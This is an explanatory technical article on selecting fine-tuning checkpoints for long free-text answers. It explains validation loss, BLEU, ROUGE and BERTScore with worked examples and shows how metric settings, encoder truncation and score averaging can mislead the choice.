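# Choosing fine-tuning checkpoints for free-form answers with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and what these scores miss

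## Why free-text answers make it hard to choose a checkpoint

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further for a particular job. A developer collects examples of the job done well, which for question answering means questions paired with good answers, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Each training step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model after 1,400 steps differs slightly from the model after 400. Training software saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and someone has to decide which one to keep.

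When the answers are long free text, developers often choose a checkpoint by comparing each one's answers with reference answers, usually written by people. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share, while BERTScore represents the words as vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. The developer combines the scores and keeps the checkpoint with the highest result. This is an indirect way to find the best model, since a text can resemble a good answer without being one. The drawbacks of more direct methods help explain why it is popular.

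### The selection rule

*HelpSteer3* (2025) gives an ordinary example of choosing a checkpoint. It trained a feedback-writing model for one epoch (a full pass through the training data), which took 1,858 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. The checkpoint from step 1,400, about three quarters of the way through, did best on the 5% of the data set aside for validation.

Questions and reference answers set aside like this form a validation set, which is used to choose between checkpoints and not for training. A careful developer also keeps a separate test set and uses it only to measure the chosen checkpoint. The validation score isn't suitable for this because the checkpoint may have been chosen partly through luck on those particular questions.

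Write $\mathcal{C} = \{c_1, \dots, c_T\}$ for the checkpoints of one training run, $V$ for the validation set, and $S(c; V)$ for a score that says how well checkpoint $c$ does on $V$. The selection rule is then

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} S(c; V),$$

which reads "keep the checkpoint at which $S$ is largest". Where a lower number is better, the rule takes the smallest instead. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state the rule in essentially this form and set beside it the laziest alternative, which is to keep the last checkpoint $c_T$ and look at no validation data at all. Across 75 training runs they found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints. So the choice can matter, although how much of that gap a validation set of a given size can recover is a separate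 question.

The formula itself is trivial. All the difficulty is in $S$.

### Short answers and long ones

For some tasks $S$ is easy. If the questions are maths problems with numerical answers, the developer can have each checkpoint answer every validation question, put the answers into a standard format, and count how many are identical to the reference. Chang and colleagues use this kind of exact match as one of their scores. Apart from occasional formatting problems, an answer is right if and only if it matches the reference.

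Suppose the question is why a water pipe burst in January, and the reference answer is "The water in the pipe froze, and because water expands as it turns to ice, the pressure split the metal." One checkpoint writes: "Ice takes up more room than the liquid it forms from. When the cold reached the pipe, the walls had no room to give and cracked." Both explanations are correct, but they have almost no phrases in common. Exact match gives the checkpoint's answer zero, and it would give zero to nearly every paragraph from every other checkpoint too, so it can't be used to choose between them.

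People can grade free-text answers, but grading every checkpoint this way is slow. Ten checkpoints answering 300 questions each produce 3,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one grader needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for a single training run. A developer who then tries a different learning rate has to start again. Technical explanations that the grader has to check will probably take longer than two minutes each.

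Researchers who have graded answers by hand have kept the job small. In *LIMA* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 examples and picked checkpoints manually, but they used 50 development questions and looked only between the fifth and tenth epochs. In *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* (2022), Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues trained models to write one-sentence answers to web search questions and hired crowd workers to mark them right or wrong. They paid ten cents per question-and-answer pair and assigned five workers to each. On one dataset, they evaluated 1,000 of roughly 100,000 available questions because marking more would have cost too much, even though they were grading only finished models and the answers were sentences rather than paragraphs.

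More than one grader is often necessary, too, because graders disagree. *LIMA* reports that crowd workers choosing the better of two answers had an agreement score of 82%, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie.

### What validation loss measures

There is a much cheaper number, and training software usually reports it anyway. Validation loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answers, a token being a word or a piece of one. For question $x_i$ with reference tokens $y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}, \dots$ and $N$ reference tokens in all,

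$$L(c; V) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \log p_c\left(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j}\right).$$

A checkpoint that gives the next reference token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ and ranks checkpoints in the same order. Computing the loss requires no generated answers or graders.

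The loss is nonetheless a weak guide to what the model will write, because the software supplies the correct text so far at every position and measures only the next token. In the formula, $y_{i,<j}$ stands for all the reference tokens before position $j$. Suppose a checkpoint left to itself would open with "The metal had rusted". To calculate the loss, the software instead gives it the reference opening, "The water in the pipe", and records the probability of "froze", which may well be high. The bad opening raises the loss only at the first few tokens, whereas in real use every later sentence would have to follow from it.

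Training works the same way, under the name teacher forcing. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains the consequence, known as exposure bias. The model's own output never enters the loss, so training doesn't correct how an early mistake changes what comes next, and small errors can compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a position paper, calls teacher forcing a "comfort zone" because however wrong one prediction is, the next one starts from the true text again. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, measured the effect on responses of more than 100 tokens. It added up how far a small model's predictions diverged from those of the larger model it was learning to imitate, once with the correct preceding text and once with the small model's own. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses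 got longer.

This argument may overstate how much accumulated errors matter for ordinary text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a large effect for audio, but cites experimental evidence that these errors may not hurt text models much.

The loss also gives credit for only one wording, a weakness that doesn't depend on snowballing. Suppose the reference has "froze" at some position, where "iced up" would be just as good and "rusted" would be wrong. An early checkpoint gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while a later one gives them 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01. The later checkpoint is wrong here one time in a hundred instead of one in five, yet its loss at this position is higher, at 3.0 against 0.92. Models trained for many passes over the same data tend to assign very high probability to particular wordings, so their loss can rise while their answers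 improve.

### Where loss and answer quality part ways

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, reports that validation loss began to worsen after one epoch, while further epochs improved human preference ratings. The team trained for 16 epochs and chose the final fine-tuned model with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The *LIMA* researchers picked checkpoints by hand because they had found no correlation between perplexity and the quality of the generated text.

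Gabburo and colleagues chose checkpoints with an answer-ranking model instead of the loss. Their project already included this model, which was trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They had each checkpoint answer a set of validation questions, scored the answers with the ranking model, and kept the checkpoint with the highest average. When they read outputs from different checkpoints themselves, the ranking scores matched their judgements better than the loss did. They gave no figure for the agreement, so this is an informal observation.

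In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 synthetic examples for 15 epochs and published results for every epoch. After each epoch, the checkpoint answered 100 held-out questions, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge compared its answers with reference answers. They scored each checkpoint by its length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins after correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers. They then ran all 15 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of 805 instructions that uses the same kind of comparison.

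| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, held-out questions (%) | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have kept epoch 2, which had a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval. A held-out comparison instead led to epoch 11, which had a win rate of 29.77%, although the loss had almost doubled by then. If the losses are in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a reference token had fallen from about 31% to 11%.

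From epoch 7 onwards, every checkpoint scored between 28% and 31% on AlpacaEval, and the last one beat the one the researchers chose. Nearly all the benefit came from not stopping at epoch 2. Comparing answers avoided that mistake, but keeping the final checkpoint would have avoided it too, without using the validation set. The same model also judged the answers in both selection and testing, so the improvement reflects that model's preference and not necessarily correctness.

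Newer work avoids that last problem by using tasks with checkable answers. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a small model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 10 of 11 runs the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 6.7 points. That range is probably a little high, because the researchers measured it on the same questions they had used to identify the best checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found a smaller difference on maths and commonsense questions, where the lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. Later checkpoints aren't always better, though. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), success on simulated household tasks kept improving long after the loss had reached its lowest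 point, but a few late checkpoints did much worse.

Validation loss is still useful for some comparisons. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four tasks from real customers and had a language model grade the output. When they varied the learning rate and batch size and trained every run for a single epoch, lower loss went with better grades. The rank correlations lay between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss always had a better grade. When they instead varied the number of epochs, using a separate run for each, the loss reached its minimum at about two epochs and then rose, while the grades held steady or improved up to eight. So the loss is a reasonable way to compare runs of equal length but a poor way to decide how long to train, which is mostly what choosing a checkpoint within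 a run involves.

They also found that the extra epochs did harm that neither the grades nor a comparison with reference answers would show. On the customer-support task, one model's accuracy on a general test of instruction-following fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

Sometimes the low-loss checkpoint is the one to keep. On programming problems in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best by the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests. That measure favors varied attempts, and a model's attempts vary more before its answers converge on one wording. Developers who plan to continue with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for good outputs, also have reason to watch the loss. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the checkpoint that scored best after fine-tuning was usually not the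 best after reinforcement learning, and the loss helped predict which one would be. Neither exception applies to a developer who wants to deploy a fine-tuned model that writes one good explanation per question.

### The appeal of reference-based scores

Such a developer needs a score for the text each checkpoint writes that doesn't take 100 hours of reading. The ranking model of Gabburo and colleagues provides one, but somebody first has to train such a model on answers that people have marked right or wrong. Kaur and colleagues get scores from comparisons made by an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare answers), but a single run requires 1,500 judged answers.

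BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore need only the generated answers and the reference answers, which the validation set already contains. Counting shared words in 3,000 answers takes an ordinary computer very little time. BERTScore has to run a language model over the texts, but a small one is enough. With the software version and settings fixed, the same answers always get the same score, so a colleague elsewhere can reproduce it exactly. A panel of graders can't guarantee that consistency. Unlike validation loss, these scores depend on the whole answer the model generated. If a checkpoint starts its explanation with rust and continues from there, every sentence about rust is compared with the reference.

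## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are computed

Each of the three scores takes a generated answer and a reference answer and returns a number, normally between 0 and 1, that rises as the two texts become more alike. One short example is enough to work through all of them. The question is why spreading salt on an icy road helps, and the texts are these:

- Reference answer: "The ice melts because salt lowers the freezing point of water."
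- Wrong answer: "The ice melts because salt raises the freezing point of water."
- Right answer: "Salty water freezes at a lower temperature, so the ice turns to liquid."

The wrong answer changes one word of the reference and so reverses the physics, while the right answer makes the same point as the reference in different words. The hand calculations below ignore capitals and punctuation. The reference and the wrong answer each have 11 words, and the right answer has 13.

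### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to replace slow and expensive human grading of machine translations. The score combines a modified n-gram precision with a penalty for short answers (*TensorBLEU*, 2025).

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and n-gram precision is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to exploit. An answer consisting of the word "the" eleven times would have perfect single-word precision, because "the" is in the reference. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2/11. Write $C_{\hat{y}}(g)$ for the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the answer $\hat{y}$, and $C_{y}(g)$ for the number of times it occurs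 in the reference $y$. Then

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(C_{\hat{y}}(g),\; C_{y}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} C_{\hat{y}}(g)},$$

where both sums run over the distinct n-grams of the answer.

Ten of the wrong answer's 11 words match. It has ten two-word sequences, and eight match because the other two contain "raises". Three of its nine three-word sequences and four of its eight four-word sequences also contain "raises". The precisions are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8. A single wrong word lowers the precision more as the sequence length $n$ increases, which is how BLEU takes word order into account.

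BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean and multiplies the result by the brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. The wrong answer is exactly as long as the reference, so its penalty is $e^{0} = 1$ and its score is

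$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{8}{10} \cdot \tfrac{6}{9} \cdot \tfrac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.70.$$

The penalty is needed because precision alone would favor answers that stop early. An answer that breaks off after "The ice melts because" has a precision of 1 for all four sequence lengths, since every sequence in it occurs in the reference. With $c = 4$ and $r = 11$, the penalty lowers its score from 1 to $e^{-1.75}$, or about 0.17.

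The right answer shares three words with the reference ("water", "the" and "ice") and one two-word sequence ("the ice"). Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 3/13, 1/12, 0/11 and 0/10. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so the right answer gets a BLEU of 0, the same as an unrelated answer.

This harshness mattered little in BLEU's original use, which was to score a whole test set at once. The matches for all the answers are added up before dividing, and over thousands of sentences some four-word sequence nearly always matches. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, notes that zero counts are rare for this reason. Computing BLEU for each answer separately often produces zero counts, so it needs smoothing, which replaces them with small positive numbers. Exponential smoothing, one of several methods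 and the default in the widely used SacreBLEU software, treats the first zero count as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. This raises the right answer's score from 0 to 0.07. Another method, adding one to the numerator and denominator of every precision beyond single words, raises it to 0.13.

Answer length can also affect the corpus score (all counts pooled) and the average of sentence scores differently. Suppose a checkpoint answers two questions whose references have 100 words each, and its answers have 50 and 150 words. The pooled answers have 200 words, the same as the references, so there is no brevity penalty. When the answers are scored separately, the penalty reduces the short answer's score by 63%. Pooling also gives long answers more influence because they contribute more n-grams. For checkpoint selection, the average of smoothed sentence scores is usually easier to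 work with because it gives every question the same weight and provides a score for each answer that can be inspected later.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. A good summary must cover the reference's content, so ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference that reappears in the generated text. The software at first produced a single score, and later versions added separate recall, precision and F-measure, according to the release notes on GitHub.

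ROUGE-N counts matching n-grams with the same clipping as BLEU, but keeps each value of $n$ apart. If $m_n$ is the number of matches, and the answer and the reference contain $a_n$ and $b_n$ n-grams,

$$P_n = \frac{m_n}{a_n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{m_n}{b_n}, \qquad F1_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n} = \frac{2 m_n}{a_n + b_n}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low unless both are reasonably high. Like BLEU's brevity penalty, it can penalize answers that are too short, and it also penalizes answers that are too long.

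For the right answer, $m_1 = 3$, so single-word precision is 3/13, recall is 3/11, and ROUGE-1 F1 is $6/24 = 0.25$. ROUGE-2 F1 is $2/22$, or 0.09. The wrong answer scores 0.91 on ROUGE-1 and 0.80 on ROUGE-2. Unlike BLEU, ROUGE-1 doesn't fall to zero when longer sequences fail to match, so it still distinguishes a loosely related answer from an unrelated one.

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The answer "Salt lowers the freezing point of water because the ice melts" uses exactly the words of the reference but makes the melting the cause instead of the effect. It still gets the maximum ROUGE-1 score of 1.00. Its BLEU is 0.72, slightly above the score of the answer with "raises", because the reordering breaks only the word sequences that cross a join between the moved pieces.

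ROUGE-L is more sensitive to a reversal like this. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. A program finds its length by filling in a table of values $L(i,j)$, each of which is the length for the first $i$ words of one text and the first $j$ words of the other. When word $i$ and word $j$ are the same, $L(i,j) = L(i-1,j-1) + 1$. Otherwise, $L(i,j)$ is the larger of $L(i-1,j)$ and $L(i,j-1)$. Dividing the final length by the answer's length gives precision, and dividing it by the reference's length gives recall.

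The longest common subsequence for the reversed explanation is "salt lowers the freezing point of water", seven words out of 11, so ROUGE-L F1 falls to 0.64. The subsequence for the wrong answer leaves out only "raises" and has ten words, which gives 0.91. For the right answer, it is just "the ice". "Water" also occurs in both texts, but it comes before "the ice" in one and after it in the other, so it can't extend the subsequence. ROUGE-L F1 is $4/24$, or 0.17.

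A variant called ROUGE-Lsum treats each line of text as a separate sentence, compares every sentence of the reference with every sentence of the answer, and takes the union of the matched words. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used package, offers both versions under the names rougeL and rougeLsum. The difference matters when an explanation has several sentences. Suppose the reference is "Salt dissolves in water. The freezing point falls." and a checkpoint writes the same two sentences in the opposite order. ROUGE-L matches only one of them and gives 0.50. ROUGE-Lsum matches both and gives 1.00 if a line break separates the sentences.

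That condition can distort checkpoint selection. If the references are single paragraphs without line breaks, the swapped answer scores 0.50 when it is also one paragraph and 1.00 when it puts each sentence on its own line. A checkpoint could therefore gain on ROUGE-Lsum by learning to use line breaks, even if the wording of its explanations stayed the same. Splitting all texts into sentences before scoring removes the problem, and Google's package has an option that does this.

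### BERTScore

BLEU and ROUGE both give credit only for words that match the reference. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to credit paraphrases too, and tested it on machine translation and image captions. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because only the first repeats "people like".

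BERTScore first runs both texts through an encoder, a language model that turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vector depends on both the token and the surrounding text, so "point" gets one vector in "freezing point" and another in "point at the door". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, the cosine equals their inner product $\mathbf{y}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j$.

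Each token is then matched with whichever token in the other text is most similar to it. Averaging these best matches over the reference gives recall, and averaging them over the answer gives precision:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{y}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{y}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

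The following table shows the procedure for a few words from the reference (rows) and the right answer (columns). The similarities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented similarities | salty | water | freezes | lower | temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | **0.88** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| lowers | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.50 | **0.84** | 0.47 |
| freezing | 0.44 | 0.55 | **0.90** | 0.46 | 0.62 |
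| point | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | **0.70** |

Recall is the average of the highest numbers in each row, shown in bold: $(0.88 + 0.84 + 0.90 + 0.70)/4 = 0.83$. Precision is the average of the highest numbers in each column. Four of these are the same bold numbers, and the fifth is 0.60, for "water" and "salt". Precision is therefore $3.92/5 = 0.78$, and F1 is 0.81. "Salt" is matched with both "salty" and "water" because the matching is greedy, meaning that each token gets its own best match even if another token already has the same one. BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping to limit this reuse.

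This is a large improvement over the right answer's ROUGE-1 of 0.25, but the wrong answer can also score high. Its corresponding words are "salt", "raises", "freezing" and "point", and all but "raises" are matched with identical words in the reference. If those three similarities are 0.98 and the one between "lowers" and "raises" is 0.90, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96.

High similarities between opposites, such as 0.90, are to be expected because encoders usually learn their vectors by predicting hidden words from the surrounding text. In "adding salt ___ the freezing point", both "lowers" and "raises" fit the grammar and the topic. Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors, and antonyms fit the same gaps more often than most pairs of words, since anything that can rise can usually fall. The other ten words are also identical here, so the encoder computes both vectors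 from the same context. A good encoder may still separate the two verbs to some extent, especially if it has learned which statement about salt is true. The degree of separation depends on the encoder and has to be tested with small edits that change the meaning.

Even when the encoder does separate "lowers" from "raises", averaging limits how much that one word reduces the score. If the other similarities stayed the same, the similarity between "lowers" and "raises" would have to drop below 0.29 before the wrong fragment scored less than the right one. In the full 11-word sentence, a similarity of 0 for that word and 1 for the other ten would still give a score of 0.91.

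Zhang and colleagues offer one way to make important words count for more, inverse document frequency (idf) weighting. If $M$ is the number of reference answers, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right),$$

and recall becomes a weighted average of the row maxima. With 300 references, a token found in all of them has weight 0, while one found in three has weight 4.6. The software also adds one to the counts so that a token absent from every reference can have a weight. This would give "lowers" more influence than "the", but it would not rescue the example. Even if "lowers" carried all the weight, the wrong fragment's recall would be 0.90, still above the right one's unweighted 0.83.

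The weights also depend on the validation set. If every question is about salt, the word "salt" gets almost no weight. *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the PyPI page for Zhang and colleagues' software, warns that the weights become unreliable when there are few references. The software leaves them off by default.

The last, optional step is baseline rescaling. Raw scores from the default English encoder bunch together near the top of the scale, a narrow working range that makes them hard to read. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, computed the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs, and replaced each score $s$ with

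$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

On the example files supplied with the package, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, so two texts with a raw score of 0.83 are roughly no more alike than two random sentences. Rescaling cannot change which checkpoint has the highest BERTScore, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

### Settings that change the scores

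BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can each be computed in more than one way. Post shows that the main source of variation in BLEU is tokenization, the rule for cutting text into words. The same German-to-English translations, scored against the same references, got 31.2 with one common tokenizer and 33.0 with the official one, on BLEU's usual 0-to-100 scale. Across 12 language pairs, the choice of processing changed the score by about one point on average. The number of references had a larger effect. One English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 against a single reference and 25.25 against two, because a second reference supplies more n-grams to match.

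Post released SacreBLEU to settle these choices. The software takes ordinary text, tokenizes it itself, and prints a short string recording settings such as case, number of references, smoothing and version. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that many researchers leave the string out. It also found, in its own test, that standardizing the punctuation and applying a more aggressive tokenizer raised BLEU by several points without any change to the translations.

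Settings matter even in an example as small as the salt sentences. All the numbers in this table follow from the formulas above.

| Score and settings | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no smoothing | 0.70 | 0 |
| BLEU, exponential smoothing | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| BLEU, exponential smoothing, capitals and punctuation kept | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
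| ROUGE-1 F1, with stemming | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L F1, with stemming | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the right one in every row. Keeping capitals and punctuation, as SacreBLEU does by default, raises the wrong answer's score because the full stop counts as one more matching token. It lowers the right answer's score because its only matching pair of words, "the ice", begins with a capital in the reference. Stemming strips endings from words, so "freezes" matches "freezing" and "lower" matches "lowers". This raises the right answer's ROUGE-1 to 0.42 but doesn't change its ROUGE-L, because the newly matched words come in a different order.

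If every checkpoint in a run is scored with the same settings, a setting affects the choice between them only when it changes their order. Stemming can change the order of two answers. Another wrong answer, "Salt makes the road rough, which breaks the ice," shares four words with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40 with or without stemming. The right answer scores 0.25 without stemming and 0.42 with it, so it ranks above the wrong one only when stemming is on. A developer therefore needs to fix the settings before looking at the results, to avoid choosing settings that favor a preferred checkpoint.

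In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how ROUGE's settings affect scores on a standard news summarization task. For comparison, the five best published models differed by an average of 0.50 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.53 on ROUGE-L, out of 100. Stemming added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1, and reporting recall instead of F1 added 10.88. Failing to split the summaries into sentences lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17 points. ROUGE-L in the original program takes sentence boundaries into account, so it corresponds to rougeLsum in Google's package. Of the 2,834 papers Grusky reviewed, only 5% listed their ROUGE parameters.

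ROUGE scores also depend on the software used. Grusky tested 17 packages against the original ROUGE program on about 13,000 summaries, and all but one had scoring errors. Google's package did fairly well. With stemming off, its ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-Lsum scores matched the original on every summary. With stemming on, between 6% and 19% of those scores differed. Its plain rougeL score differed from the original on 97% of the summaries, presumably because it ignores sentence boundaries. Hugging Face's widely used evaluation library calls Google's package with stemming off and returns all four scores. A developer who asks it for "ROUGE-L" gets the version that ignores line breaks.

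BERTScore's main setting is the encoder. The default for English is RoBERTa-large, whose 24 layers each produce their own set of vectors. The package uses layer 17, which Zhang and colleagues chose because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from a 2016 competition. That layer may not be the best one for long technical explanations. The package's readme, *bert score*, recommends a newer encoder, DeBERTa, because its scores correlate better with human ratings than RoBERTa's.

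The choice between precision, recall and F1 can also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared all three with human ratings of whole translation systems. For translation into English from six languages, every version had a correlation of at least 0.98. For Turkish, where there were only five systems to compare, the correlation was 0.79 for precision, 0.05 for recall and 0.50 for F1, and idf weighting raised the F1 correlation to 0.83. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few systems. But a training run often has only five or ten checkpoints, so developers may face the same instability.

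BERTScore implementations also differ in smaller ways. The reference version lets ordinary words match the special markers that the encoder adds at the start and end of a text, whereas SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit, turns this off by default. Double spaces in an answer create extra tokens for RoBERTa, so the package's PyPI page advises removing them first. It also advises reporting the code that the package prints with each result, which names the encoder, layer, idf setting and software versions. This code and SacreBLEU's string are easy to save with the scores.

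### Answers longer than the encoder's limit

Most encoders used for BERTScore accept at most 512 tokens at once. The start and end markers take up two, leaving 510 for the text, or somewhat under 400 English words. Detailed explanations are often longer. According to PyPI, the original package truncates longer texts and scores only the first 510 tokens.

BERTScore ignores everything after the first 510 tokens of an answer, so an error in the conclusion of a 700-token explanation doesn't affect the score. If two checkpoints write the same first 510 tokens, they get the same BERTScore even if one then finishes the argument correctly and the other repeats a sentence until it reaches 2,000 tokens. The reference is cut at the same length, so an answer that puts its conclusion first may not be compared with the reference's conclusion. BLEU and standard ROUGE have no such limit, although Grusky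 found two ROUGE packages that truncate by default.

Other implementations handle long answers differently, and it isn't always obvious how:

- The audio-captioning library aac-metrics' *aac_metrics.classes.bert_score_mrefs module* has a default maximum of 64 tokens. That is plenty for a caption, but it would remove most of an explanation.
- The documentation for a popular PyTorch version, Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, gives a maximum length of 512 and says that longer sequences are trimmed. A separate truncation switch is off by default, however, so it is worth testing one overlong answer before relying on the scores.
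- Hugging Face's version can crash with some encoders. A contributor, xodn348 (2026), in *fix(bertscore): cap model_max_length to prevent Rust tokenizer OverflowError*, traced the problem to encoders that declare no maximum length, among them a large DeBERTa model. The software fills the gap with an enormous number that a later step can't handle. The proposed repair caps the length at 512, which stops the crash by bringing back truncation.

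Silent truncation is a worse problem for checkpoint selection than a crash, because it is easy to miss and answer length often changes during training. If answers are 300 tokens long at early checkpoints and 800 at late ones, BERTScore covers all of each early answer but less than two thirds of each late one. The simplest safeguard is to run the encoder's tokenizer over every answer and reference, and record how many exceed the limit at each checkpoint.

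If many answers are too long for the encoder, one with a longer input is the cleaner solution. ModernBERT, which *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2025) introduced, takes up to 8,192 tokens, and a newer implementation of the score, modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses it by default. Its scores are on a different scale from RoBERTa's, so a developer who switches has to score every checkpoint again. They also need to recheck the choice of layer, preferably against a few dozen answers that people have graded.

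## Why and how overlap and embedding scores are combined

In the salt example, ROUGE and BERTScore both rank the wrong answer first. But they often fail on different answers, which is the main reason to combine them.

Suppose the reference answer says that a boiler needs "a 22 mm copper pipe" and a checkpoint writes "a 15 mm copper pipe". An embedding score may treat the two numbers as near-synonyms, but BLEU gives no credit for "15" or for any word sequence that contains it. BLEU also gives a correct paraphrase little credit when its wording differs from the reference, whereas an embedding score can reflect the shared meaning. A checkpoint that scores well on both has probably kept the exact terms without having to copy the reference's phrasing.

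*A Multi-Model Metric-based Selection Framework for Abstractive Text summarization* (2026) gives essentially this reason for averaging ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore. Several fine-tuned models each summarize the same article, and the system keeps the summary with the highest average. The system scores each summary against the article itself, so copying the article's wording raises the scores even more than it would with a separate reference.

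### When averaging reduces error

The other argument for combining is statistical. Suppose each score equals a checkpoint's true quality plus an error, both scores are on the same scale, and their errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging cuts the typical error by 29% when the scores' errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), by only 5% when their correlation is 0.8, and not at all when it is 1. Averaging can also increase the error if the scores differ enough in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, the plain average is worse than the better score alone once the other score's errors are more than 1.3 times as large.

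So averaging the two scores cancels their errors only where those errors differ. When both scores rank one answer above another, any average with positive weights keeps that order. Both scores rank the wrong salt answer above the right one, so changing the weights would not correct the order.

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, measured how much automatic metrics differ. They collected 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering dialogue, image description, summarization and translation. For every two metrics, they calculated how often the two ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders. The average share was 0.20 for two automatic metrics and 0.35 for an automatic metric and a human rating. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so at 0.20 two automatic metrics would disagree about nine of them. That leaves some room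 for averaging to help, but the automatic metrics agree with each other much more than they agree with human judgement.

Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic scores, which allows much more flexible combinations than an average. The rank correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4 on new data. The inputs included BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, though newer scores might do better.

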